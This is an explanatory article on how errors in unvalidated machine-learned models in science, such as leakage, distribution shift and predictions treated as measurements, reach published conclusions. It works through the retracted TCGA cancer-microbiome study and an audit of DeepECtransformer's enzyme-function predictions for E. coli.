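# How Errors in Unvalidated Machine-Learned Models Enter Scientific Theory and Applications

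## How an error in a learned model reaches a scientific conclusion

A learned model is a function whose parameters have been fitted to data by machine learning. In science it usually predicts something a researcher would otherwise measure or compute, such as the folded shape of a protein, the energy of a crystal or the distance to a galaxy. The researcher collects examples with known answers, fits the model to them, and runs it on cases where the answer is unknown. Researchers judge predictions against the ground truth, which is the known answer from a measurement or another independent source.

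Scientists use learned models to save computation and measurement. Materials scientists compute crystal energies with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) reports that these calculations take up to 45% of computing time on the British supercomputer Archer2. A learned model is less accurate but orders of magnitude faster. Similarly, astronomers may have images of millions of objects but careful measurements of only a few. They can fit a model to those few and use it to predict values for the rest of the catalogue, a practice that *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (Hogg and Villar, 2024) calls label transfer. The catalogue then contains a column of predictions that looks just like a column of measurements, and people who download it may well treat the predictions as measurements.

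Prediction of this general kind has spread widely. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched the titles and abstracts of scholarly works for 255 machine-learning techniques and found 4.9 million publications dated 1990 to 2025. Such publications make up 15% of the literature in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine. The total needs some care because it includes papers that mention linear or logistic regression, which long predate machine learning, and because a technique named in an abstract may not have replaced a measurement. The trend is more informative than the total. Since about 2015, work using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has grown faster than the literature as a whole in the physical, life, health and social sciences. Work using linear or logistic regression, whose coefficients a researcher can interpret,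 has mostly kept pace with the literature or fallen behind it.

### Two meanings of "cross-validated"

Authors often vouch for a model by calling it cross-validated, and the word has two quite different meanings.

In machine learning, "cross-validation" normally means k-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides one dataset into k parts, fits the model to all but one of them, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. With 1,000 records and k = 10, each round fits the model to 900 records and tests it on the other 100. The reported score is the average over the ten rounds. This is a repeated held-out test, which means that each round tests the model on examples that were not used to fit it but usually come from the same source.

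Laboratory chemists use the term "cross validation" differently. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), an international guideline on measuring drug concentrations in biological samples, requires it when a study involves several analytical methods or laboratories, to show how their results relate. This is much closer to independent validation, which checks a model against evidence that does not share its training data, processing or assumptions.

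A model can do very well on the first kind of check and fail the second. A user wants to know the model's expected loss, R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], where f(X) is the prediction, Y is the true answer, L is the penalty for the difference between them, and the average is over the cases the model will be used on. A k-fold test instead averages over cases from the dataset. If a flaw runs through the whole dataset, it is in both the training and test parts, so reproducing it improves the model's test score.

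Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in real use reaches a model during training or testing. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. A random split puts segments from the same person in both the training and test sets, so the model can improve its score by recognising the person. For a claim about new patients, the dataset has only 30 independent cases, not 600. Repeating the split many times produces a steady score, but that score still measures performance on people the model has already seen. Leakage also occurs when a researcher uses the full dataset to pick the most informative variables and only then divides it. Leakage can be unintentional, and Baygin and colleagues count it among the major obstacles to reproducible machine-learning research.

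Validation can mislead even when the training and validation sets are cleanly split. For *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) selected 433 real chest X-rays so that, in the training and validation sets, every image of an enlarged heart was taken with the beam passing front to back and every healthy image with the beam passing back to front. Their model reached 97.9% accuracy on the held-out validation images but only 39.6% on 53 test images with the pairing reversed, which is worse than random guessing. All the labels were correct. Because the experimenters created the perfect pairing themselves, the result demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often hospital data contain a similar pairing.

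When researchers rely on internal tests alone, errors can reach a published conclusion in four ways: the training data or processing is flawed, the training cases differ from the cases where the model is used, later statistical analyses treat predictions as exact, or predictions feed back into new experiments or new training data.

### Flawed training data or processing

Random mistakes in training data tend to cancel as the dataset grows. Mistakes that all point the same way do not. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, a separate paper from the X-ray study despite the shared title and first author, write each observation as

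y = θ + ε + b

where θ is the true value, ε is random noise and b is a slowly changing instrument error that the analyst does not know about. The estimate settles on θ plus the long-run average of b. Further data shrink the error bar around the wrong number. In their simulations the usual diagnostics stayed normal throughout. A model fitted to such observations would inherit the offset.

Calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, is one of the diagnostics that can fail here. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it marks as 80% certain are correct. Checking this requires comparing the predictions with true answers, and if the same faulty instrument supplied those answers too, the check does not reveal the error.

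Even when every record in a dataset is accurate, the way the dataset was assembled can cause errors. Research groups specialise, so a material's chemistry gives some information about who made it and when. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) tested whether that information is enough to predict a material's properties. One model predicted the author, journal and year of publication from chemical descriptors, and a second predicted the property from those predictions alone. Under 10-fold cross-validation, this two-step method identified the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar-cell materials with an accuracy of 0.900, against 0.899 for a model that used the chemistry directly. For the most heat-resistant tenth of metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, the accuracies were 0.901 and 0.923.

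Those near-ties are weaker evidence than they look, because when only one material in ten belongs to the top group, answering "no" every time already scores about 0.90. Jablonka also notes that the size of the effect depends on the metric. The result for light-emitting molecules is stronger evidence, since the bibliographic guesses predicted emission wavelength better than a constant guess, though worse than predictions from chemistry. For battery capacity, they were no better than guessing the average value. So the shortcut exists in some datasets but not others, and a researcher can't tell from a good k-fold score whether a particular dataset has it.

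### Distribution shift

A model that is accurate on the cases it was trained on can be inaccurate on cases that differ from them, a difference called distribution shift. Science is especially exposed to this problem because researchers tend to want predictions for things nobody has studied yet.

The Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal properties, keeps growing, so models trained on an older version can be tested on newer entries. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (2022) reported that models trained on the 2018 version could do severely worse on compounds new to the 2021 version. In *On the redundancy in large material datasets* (2023), the typical error for formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements, was 4.0 to 7.3 times as large on the newer entries as on the ordinary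 held-out test, depending on the type of model. For the band gap, an electronic property, the ratio in the same database was only 1.3. These models are now dated, but the ratio varied so much between two properties in one database that a researcher cannot assume a shift is harmless because an earlier one was.

More data of the old kind may not help either. Solar-cell researchers have moved from perovskites based mainly on methylammonium to ones rich in formamidinium, a different organic ion. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) compared models trained on records up to 2018 with ones trained on the same number of records from the whole period 2012 to 2025. The models trained on older records generalised poorly to recent materials, and adding more of those records did not make up for the mismatch. Splitting the data by date exposes this problem, which a random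 k-fold split hides by mixing old and new records in every fold.

### Predictions treated as exact data

The next opportunity for error comes when someone uses the model's predictions in a downstream analysis, meaning a later study, database or decision. Hogg and Villar explain why errors that are tolerable in single predictions can become serious when many predictions are combined. A regression model typically reduces its overall error by shifting its predictions for uncertain cases towards values that were common in its training set. Averaging over many objects reduces the random error but does not remove this bias.

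Suppose each prediction has random noise of 10 units and a shared offset of 1 unit. For a single object, the offset hardly matters. In the mean of 10,000 objects, the noise falls to 10/√10,000 = 0.1, but the offset stays at 1, ten times the apparent uncertainty. Hogg and Villar stress that this happens even without distribution shift. Salerno (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, and Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that high accuracy does not protect against this problem. Egami and Shin give this warning about AI measurements that are more than 90% accurate.

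Lists of promising candidates have a related problem when good candidates are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 candidate materials are good, and a model finds 90% of the good ones but wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Its list will contain 900 good materials and 9,990 bad ones.

| | Model passes | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not good | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
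| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The model classifies 99% of all candidates correctly, but only 900 of its 10,890 hits, or about 8%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad candidates, about 99% of the same model's hits would have been real. The share is much lower in the actual search because good candidates are far rarer there. For half the hits to be real, the model would have to pass fewer than one in a thousand bad candidates.

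Whether 8% is a good result depends on how the hits are used. For a laboratory that tests every hit, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 8% means far fewer tests for each success. But if a database publishes the hits as discoveries, about 92% of those entries are wrong.

In real searches, errors are not evenly distributed. Riebesell and colleagues found that models with small average errors in predicted energy can still classify many unstable crystals as stable, because a slight error is enough to misclassify a crystal whose true energy is close to the stability threshold. They recommend judging models by the decisions they lead to and testing them on data from the same workflow as the intended search. The strictest version is a prospective test, in which researchers fix the predictions before anyone measures the outcome.

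### Feedback

Predictions can also shape the evidence that scientists later rely on, for example when they are used as training data. *SimpleFold* (2025), a protein-structure model, was trained on roughly two million structures, of which about 160,000 were measured and most were predicted by earlier models. This is common practice and not an error in itself. But predicted structures differ systematically from measured ones, and *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) shows that the difference can matter when models are trained to predict a protein's amino acid sequence from its structure. Models trained on measured structures recovered 34–44% of the sequence, while those trained on predictions from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, recovered 17–28%. The models that did best with measured structures lost the most. The paper's explanation is that predicted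 structures are smoother than real ones and that stronger models overfit the smoothness.

An error can also reach a conclusion through the choice of experiments. An autonomous laboratory may use a model to decide what to test, add the result to its data, refit the model and choose again. If the model wrongly predicts poor results in one region of the search space early on, the laboratory will run few experiments there and may never collect the data that would correct the error.

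Zhang, Ren and their co-authors simulated such a loop on an artificial problem with a known answer. The task was to find the best setting of five adjustable inputs. A surrogate model, an approximation that is fast to compute and is fitted to the results so far, started from 32 observations and guided 30 rounds of ten experiments each. Across five runs with different random seeds, its prediction error on 4,096 separate points fell and then settled at about 0.06 to 0.07, on a problem whose highest true value is about 1.0. Learning had succeeded by that measure, but in the example run where Zhang and colleagues compare the surrogate's best-ranked setting with the true optimum, the two differed.

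That comparison proves little on its own. The surrogate's choice came from a fixed list of 2,048 candidates and the true optimum from a separate, denser scan, so even an excellent surrogate would probably miss an exact match. The paper doesn't report the distance between the choice and the optimum.

A companion experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The artificial landscape had a broad, easily found hill, A, and a narrower, more remote one, B, with a higher peak. Zhang and colleagues analysed 19 of 20 runs, leaving out one that had discovered a third good region. In all 19, the surrogate ranked the neighbourhood of A above that of B, although the true averages were about 0.67 for A and 0.73 for B. This misranking was a condition for including a run, so 19 out of 19 is not an error rate, but the experiment does show what it took to reverse the ranking. Up to ten extra observations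 at random locations corrected none of the runs. The experimenters already knew where B was, and when they added observations near it, one corrected 13 runs, two corrected 16, and five corrected all 19. The surrogate's average error over the whole space did not fall correspondingly, so a laboratory tracking only that error could have missed both the mistake and its correction.

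## Cancer types predicted from misidentified bacterial DNA

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2020) reported that most types of cancer carry a characteristic mixture of microbes, and that a learned model can identify the cancer from the microbial DNA alone. The study re-examined 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of sequenced tumours of 33 types. *Nature* retracted the study four years later. Most of the microbes in its data were misidentified human DNA, and a step meant to clean the data had let the models recognise each cancer type without any microbes.

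A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, called reads. TCGA's creators wanted the human DNA, so they matched the reads to a human reference genome. Poore and colleagues searched the unmatched reads for microbes. A program called Kraken assigned reads to microbes by looking for exact matches of at least 31 DNA letters in a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. This gave a table of read counts for 17,625 samples and 1,993 genera (groups of related species). The researchers then transformed the counts to remove differences between sequencing laboratories, and trained a model for each cancer type to distinguish that type from all the others.

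Most of the models were 95–100% accurate. Some could tell a tumour from normal tissue, and others could identify a patient's cancer from microbial DNA in the blood. In a separate test on blood plasma, Poore and colleagues distinguished 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma. They proposed diagnosing cancer from microbial DNA.

The first published doubts concerned the microbes that the models relied on. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, looked up the most heavily weighted genus in each model. For bladder cancer it was a bacterium that lives on seaweed, for cervical cancer a virus of grapevines, and for prostate cancer a microbe from hydrothermal vents on the sea floor. Implausible genera don't prove that a model is wrong, but they prompted a larger team, including some of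 Kraken's developers, to reexamine the original reads. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reported two separate errors and argued that either one alone invalidated the result.

### Human DNA counted as bacterial

The first error came from assuming that reads that didn't match the human reference weren't human. Some human reads can fail to match because matching is imperfect and the references TCGA used had gaps. Gihawi and colleagues matched the unmatched reads from three cancer types to CHM13, a newer, complete human genome, and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

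Those human reads then went to Kraken, whose database contained no human genome. It did contain many draft bacterial genomes, which are unfinished assemblies, and some of these include stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. Kraken counted any human read that matched one of these stretches as bacterial. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the mislabelled stretches are often repeats, sequences that occur a great many times in the human genome, so a single repeat in a bacterial genome can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of human reads from one sample.

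Gihawi and colleagues traced the process in one bladder tumour, where the original study had counted 327,985 reads of *Streptococcus*. Using a database of finished bacterial genomes plus the human genome, they found only one such read. They then compared the tumour's roughly 12 million leftover reads with a database containing only *Streptococcus* genomes, 10,270 of them, including drafts. 1,434,287 pairs of reads matched, but 98.1% of the matching reads also matched human DNA. When they added the human genome to that database and reran the reads, the count fell to 10,792.

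Across 156 bladder samples, the average number of reads per sample for the three genera that the original study had found most abundant changed as follows:

| Genus | Original count | Recomputed count |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Ge and colleagues later extended the comparison to 4,550 samples. After they excluded entries with fewer than ten reads in both studies, half of the original counts were at least 56 times as high as the recomputed ones.

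The recomputed counts are also estimates, and strict filtering could discard real microbial DNA along with human DNA. But that loss is unlikely to explain gaps this large. *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome* (Dohlman, Mjelle et al., 2026) tested a similarly strict procedure on simulated mixtures of human and microbial reads. The procedure removed every human read and kept about 80% of the microbial ones. Filtering with an older human reference alone, as earlier studies had done, left 5 million human reads in a sample that contained no microbes.

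### How the transformation encoded the cancer type

The second error came after the counting. TCGA's samples came from several sequencing centres, whose different equipment and procedures affected the counts. Poore and colleagues tried to remove these effects with two tools, first Voom and then SNM. Voom, which was designed for measuring gene activity in a single organism, takes the logarithm of each count. Zero has no logarithm, so Voom first adds a small amount, and every zero becomes an ordinary-looking number. SNM then adjusts the values for technical differences such as the sequencing centre.

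An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two laboratories, North and South, sequence tumours, and North's values tend to be slightly higher. To correct for the difference, an analyst subtracts 0.1 from every North value and adds 0.1 to every South value. The table shows the values for a virus that is absent from all six samples.

| Sample | Cancer | Laboratory | Virus reads | After logarithm | After adjustment |
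|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adrenal | North | 0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | Adrenal | North | 0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | Adrenal | North | 0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | Lung | South | 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | Lung | South | 0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | Lung | North | 0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

After the adjustment, the rule "below 3.0 means adrenal cancer" classifies five of the six samples correctly, even though none of them contains the virus being measured. The adjustment used only the laboratory each sample came from, not the patient's cancer type. But knowing the laboratory helps predict the cancer type, and the adjusted values carry most of that information.

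One such pattern in the real data involved *Hepandensovirus*, which infects crustaceans. Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had two. Gihawi and colleagues found that after the transformation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, had exactly the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A cut-off at that value therefore selects a group in which nearly half the samples are adrenal cancers, although these make up fewer than one in 200 samples overall. The virus was the most heavily weighted feature in one of the models for this cancer.

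In its first reply to the critics, the original team argued that the difference in the virus's transformed values, about 0.006, was too small to matter. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answered that these models don't need large differences. The models were built from decision trees, which split the data at a threshold, and a threshold works as well on a small gap as on a large one if the gap is consistent.

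The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment whose data contained no microbial information. Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts could not distinguish the cancers. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding transformed values and ran the original study's code. The median model detected 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. On a standard measure of accuracy, 14 of the 32 models matched or outperformed the originals.

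It is less certain how the cancer type got into the numbers. Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know where the transformation went wrong. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer point to the adjustment for sequencing centre, because centre and cancer type were closely linked in TCGA. The original authors replied that the transformation never received the cancer type as an input, but the invented example shows that this does not rule out the transformation as the source.

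Held-out testing could not reveal either error. The study had transformed the whole table of samples together, so the test samples carried the same artificial values as the training samples. A model that had learned to predict adrenal cancer from the value 3.078874655 would be right about the test samples too. This is a form of leakage, and it is hard to notice because no sample appears in both sets. Human reads had also inflated the counts in both sets.

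### The original authors' defence

In February 2024, most of the original team published a reanalysis, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They searched their original Kraken database for human DNA and found it in 583 of 59,963 genomes, about 1%. When they removed all 145 affected genera, their models performed about as well as before. They also objected that the critics had filtered the reads with CHM13, which did not exist in 2020, and argued that this filtering had lowered the counts.

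The 1% figure offers little reassurance, since one repeat in one genome can produce a huge false count. It may also be too low, because a more sensitive search tool introduced in the same paper found 229 contaminated genomes in the smaller of the team's two databases, where the earlier tool had found 114. The point about CHM13 is a fair defence of what the team did in 2020, but it doesn't show that the reads were bacterial. In the bladder tumour described above, almost all the *Streptococcus* reads matched human DNA.

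Sepich-Poore and colleagues also pointed out that the 2020 study had checked its results with a second method, SHOGUN, and the smaller database. When they tested that method on simulated, purely human samples, about 0.003% of the reads were misclassified as microbial, which they considered negligible. But 0.003% is about 30 reads per million, and Dohlman and colleagues found a median of only 0.7 microbial reads per million in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The two methods count differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, an error rate that would hardly matter in the gut could produce more false microbial reads than real ones in a brain tumour.

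Their best argument about the transformation comes from analysing each sequencing centre separately. Within a centre, models trained on the raw counts identified cancer types about as well as models trained on the transformed counts, and they relied on similar genera. So the raw counts did contain some information about cancer type. But this comparison can't answer the main objection to the transformation. If the transformation gives every sample from a centre the same artificial mark, that mark can help a model identify cancer types only when samples from different centres are pooled, as they were in the experiment with empty data.

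The team also scrambled the cancer labels, and the models' performance collapsed. That would happen whether the models had learned from real microbes or from artificial marks, because scrambling breaks the labels' link to both.

Finally, Sepich-Poore and colleagues reanalysed TCGA's reads with much stricter filtering, a cleaned database and a newer adjustment method. They kept a species only if the reads covered at least half of its genome and, except for viruses, only if it had already been found in or on humans. Their models still distinguished 24 cancer types well. Given one tumour from each of two types, they would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time on average, or about 92% for blood samples. The reanalysis answers many of the objections to the 2020 methods, but it leaves open where the microbes came from, because skin bacteria from people handling a sample would also pass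 the filter for species found in or on humans. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals, like sequencing centres, contributed unequal mixtures of cancer types. If each hospital also had its own contaminants, a model could distinguish cancer types by recognising the hospital.

Rob Knight, the senior author of the 2020 study, complained that the critics had never examined his team's public databases. Steven Salzberg, who led the re-analysis with Gihawi and Ge, told MDedge that the study's main database had never been public and that Knight's complaint was a distraction from the errors (*The Long, Controversial Search for a 'Cancer Microbiome'*).

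*Nature* sent the criticisms and the defence to outside experts, and retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the retraction notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* that Knight later said the retraction was warranted but that the paper's major conclusions were true.

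### Papers and a company built on the data

By then other researchers had cited the paper 610 times, according to Retraction Watch. Most citations do not depend on the data, so the number of studies that used the data matters more. Gihawi and colleagues count "more than a dozen" such studies and name twelve. Becker's Hospital Review, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that dozens of groups based new work on the data. The total is probably above twelve, but nobody seems to have published a complete list.

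Together, the twelve studies inherited both errors. One used the raw counts to report that breast tumours in Asian, Black and white women contained different microbes. Another used the transformed values to predict survival in breast cancer, and its model included *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in very hot water at deep-sea vents. Gihawi and colleagues found no reads from it in their own breast cancer data.

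The most prominent of the follow-on studies, by Hermida and colleagues in *Nature Communications* (2022), used the transformed values to predict patients' survival and their response to drugs. After the 2020 paper was retracted, Hermida and colleagues told the journal where their data had come from and repeated the analysis with an updated method. They could not reproduce their results (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025, *Retraction Note*), and they retracted the paper in September 2025, about two years after the critiques were published and five and a half years after the original study. Other authors have kept their papers in print with a warning. In *Correction*, Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues (2025) told readers that an article underpinning their study of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, had been withdrawn. Their study is not among the twelve.

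Knight co-founded Micronoma in 2019 to develop cancer tests from his microbe findings (Zimmer, 2023). In January 2023 Micronoma announced that its blood test for lung cancer, OncobiotaLUNG, had received a Breakthrough Device designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company described it as the first blood test of its kind "with proven effectiveness". The designation speeds up a device's development and review, but does not mean the FDA has found that the device works. By August 2023 Micronoma had raised $17.5 million from private investors, and MDedge reported that the critiques had not changed the company's plans.

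The re-analysis by Gihawi and Ge's team covered only TCGA, so it did not evaluate OncobiotaLUNG, but it removed much of the published reason to expect such a test to work. Rijvers noted in the 2025 blog post *Cancer Microbiome Drama* that Micronoma's website was no longer accessible.

### How much microbial DNA tumours contain

Some microbes do live in tumours, and a few cause them, so a method strict enough to remove false detections should still find the real ones. In a study published in *Science Translational Medicine* in September 2025, Ge and colleagues analysed all 5,734 whole-genome samples then in TCGA. They found more than 1,000 reads of human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours but in only one of 66 non-tumour samples from the same dataset. They found no evidence of a microbial community in any of the 25 cancer types. They attribute most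 of the abundant species to contamination, including *E. coli*, which they found in 4,440 samples.

In the same issue of the journal, Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) published a larger study of different patients, *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*. They examined tumours of 22 cancer types from 8,908 people in England. Only colorectal tumours had microbial communities distinct enough to identify the site of the cancer reliably.

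Dohlman and colleagues analysed 16,369 tumour genomes from the same English project, with similar but somewhat broader findings. In most cancer types they could not distinguish the microbial signal from background, but they found real communities of bacteria, fungi and other microbes in tumours of the mouth and digestive tract. Before contaminants were removed, the median colorectal tumour had 145 microbial reads per million, compared with 0.7 in glioblastoma and 27,500 in saliva. Sepich-Poore and colleagues state that the 2020 study had classified 2.5% of all TCGA reads as microbial. That is 25,000 per million, close to the level in saliva, although the TCGA samples were mostly internal tumours and blood.

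*Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, published in April 2026, concludes that the microbial signatures of cancer types are biological. It compared the cleaned-up data from Knight's team with the data from Ge and colleagues. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, the list of microbes in one dataset was more similar to the list for the same cancer in the other dataset than to the lists for other cancers. This agreement makes it unlikely that one team's software produced the signatures. However, both datasets come from TCGA, so contamination that entered the samples at a hospital or sequencing centre would appear in both.

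Comparing the estimates with a different kind of measurement avoids part of that problem. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance*, a January 2026 study of head and neck cancer, compared estimates from TCGA's mouth tumours with bacterial abundances in a separate set of mouth tumours. The researchers had already measured those abundances by sequencing a gene that bacteria have and humans lack. The measured abundances had a correlation of 0.73 with estimates from PathSeq, a program that removes human reads before looking for microbes, and −0.03 with estimates from the 2020 study's method.

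## Enzyme functions predicted for unstudied E. coli proteins

*Escherichia coli* is one of the most thoroughly studied organisms, but biologists still don't know the precise functions of about a quarter of its proteins. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, used a learned model called DeepECtransformer to predict the functions of 464 of these proteins. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory, and all three appeared correct. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, reviewed each prediction and judged more than half of them wrong, including one of the three tested in the laboratory.

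The model describes a protein's function with an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses. The first part gives the general type of reaction, the second and third narrow it down, and the fourth usually identifies the substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on. Pseudouridine kinase, for example, is EC 2.7.1.83. The 2 stands for enzymes that move a chemical group from one molecule to another, 2.7.1 for those that move a phosphate group onto an alcohol group, and 83 for pseudouridine, the molecule that receives the phosphate group. Two enzymes with the same first three parts can have quite different jobs in the cell.

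### From sequence to EC number

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. DeepECtransformer turns each letter into a list of 128 numbers. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, then adjusts each amino acid's numbers based on those of the others, including ones far away in the chain. Further layers pick out short patterns and give each of 2,802 EC numbers a score between 0 and 1. The model assigns every EC number that scores above a threshold. If none does, a conventional search program looks for a similar enzyme in a reviewed database and copies its EC number.

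Kim and colleagues took 22 million enzyme sequences from UniProt, the most widely used database of protein functions, and split them at random, with 80% for training, 10% for setting the thresholds and 10% for testing. On about two million held-out sequences, 97% of the EC numbers the model assigned matched the database.

That is agreement with a database, though, not with experiments. Swiss-Prot, the part of UniProt that human curators review, contained only 226,325 enzymes, so about 99% of the 22 million labels must have come from TrEMBL, the part that software annotates. A random split can also put close relatives of a test protein in the training set. The unknown proteins of *E. coli* are likely to be harder, because biologists have already labelled most of the easy ones.

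For the laboratory tests, Kim and colleagues started from 295 proteins for which only DeepECtransformer had supplied a complete EC number. They kept the 179 that were likely to dissolve and randomly picked one for each of three reaction types. The three purified proteins, YgfF, YciO and YjdM, each catalysed the predicted reaction in a test tube.

Three successes are weak evidence of how accurate the 464 predictions are overall. Even if only 37% of the predictions were right, three chosen at random would all be right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

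### The case-by-case audit

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied one of the three proteins, YciO, more than a decade earlier and knew that the prediction was wrong (Thomas, 2025, *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*). She and her colleagues then compared 453 of the predictions with UniProt, other databases and the published literature.

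| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and new | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: implausible repetition of an EC number | 126 |
| Wrong: confusion with a related protein | 42 |
| Wrong: other conflict with published evidence | 77 |
| Total | 453 |

Overall, 37% of the predictions were correct and 54% were wrong. Most of the correct ones were no discovery. For 121 proteins, UniProt listed exactly the same EC number in August 2024, and 87% of those entries were already in the version that supplied the training data. Leaving out everything that UniProt already contained, in the same or a more precise form, 290 predictions remain. Of these, 3 were correct, 42 were uncertain and 245 were wrong. (Thomas, writing before the final version came out, gives slightly different counts from the preprint: 135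 predictions already in UniProt and 148 repetitions, with some functions appearing up to 12 times.)

Several *E. coli* proteins can share a function, so repeated predictions can be correct. The species has 29 known histidine kinases, for example. But DeepECtransformer gave the EC number for histidine kinase to 12 of the unknown proteins, none of which resembles any histidine kinase family. Experiments had already established other functions for eight of the 12, including FepE, which is involved in transporting iron.

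The model confused some proteins with their paralogs, which are related proteins that descend from copies of a single gene and have often taken on different roles. For example, it labelled the protein YeiI as pseudouridine kinase. YeiI does look like a sugar kinase, so EC 2.7.1 is plausible. But in *E. coli* another protein, PsuK, handles pseudouridine, and mutants without a working PsuK can't use pseudouridine as food, which they could if YeiI did the same job.

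Anyone with general knowledge of *E. coli* could spot some of the other errors. For example, the model predicted that the protein YjhQ is an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a compound that *E. coli* does not produce.

The audit relies on expert judgement, and some of its verdicts are better supported than others. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues found published evidence against 119 of the wrong predictions, but they rejected the 126 repetitions largely because the proteins belonged to the wrong families. Even without the repetitions, the refuted predictions outnumber the new correct ones 119 to 3.

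### YciO and TsaC

DeepECtransformer predicted that YciO has the same function as TsaC, a protein that carries out the first step in making t⁶A. This chemical modification is found in some transfer RNAs, the molecules that deliver amino acids when a cell builds proteins.

The prediction was a reasonable guess from the sequence. YciO and TsaC belong to the same protein family, and YciO has most of the amino acids found at TsaC's active site, where the reaction takes place. The most similar sequence in the training data had TsaC's label. Kim and colleagues also found that the parts of YciO the model weighted most heavily matched a known signature of TsaC-type enzymes. They took this as evidence that the model detected functional regions and did not rely only on overall similarity. But a region that both proteins share can't be used to tell their functions apart.

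Genetic evidence against the prediction had been in print since 2009. *Synergistic use of plant-prokaryote comparative genomics for functional annotations* (Gerdes et al., 2011) describes the experiments, using TsaC's older name, YrdC. Yeast cells that lack their own version of the TsaC gene have no t⁶A in their transfer RNA. The *E. coli* gene for TsaC restored t⁶A, but the gene for YciO did not.

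TsaC is essential in *E. coli*, but YciO is not. The researchers put the TsaC gene under the control of a chemical switch, and the bacteria could not grow when the gene was off. Adding the equivalent gene from yeast, another bacterium or an archaeon (a different kind of single-celled organism) restored growth. Extra YciO did not, so YciO cannot replace TsaC in a living cell.

YciO passed the test-tube experiment because Kim and colleagues compared its activity with published values for the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, and found it to be roughly 6 to 13 times as high. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared it with *E. coli*'s own TsaC. They put YciO's output at 0.14 nanomolar per minute and TsaC's at 2.8 micromolar per minute, which makes YciO 20,000 times slower. Both comparisons rely on measurements from other laboratories, so neither ratio is exact, but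 the comparison with TsaC is more relevant because the prediction was about a job that TsaC does in the same cell.

The experiment showed that purified YciO can catalyse the reaction, but not that this is its function, since many enzymes catalyse side reactions in a test tube that play no part in the cell. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the weak activity may be left over from an ancestor that YciO shares with TsaC. YciO's function is still unknown, but it may involve ribosomal RNA. The protein has a large positively charged patch, absent from TsaC, that could bind RNA, and in many species its gene sits near the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA.

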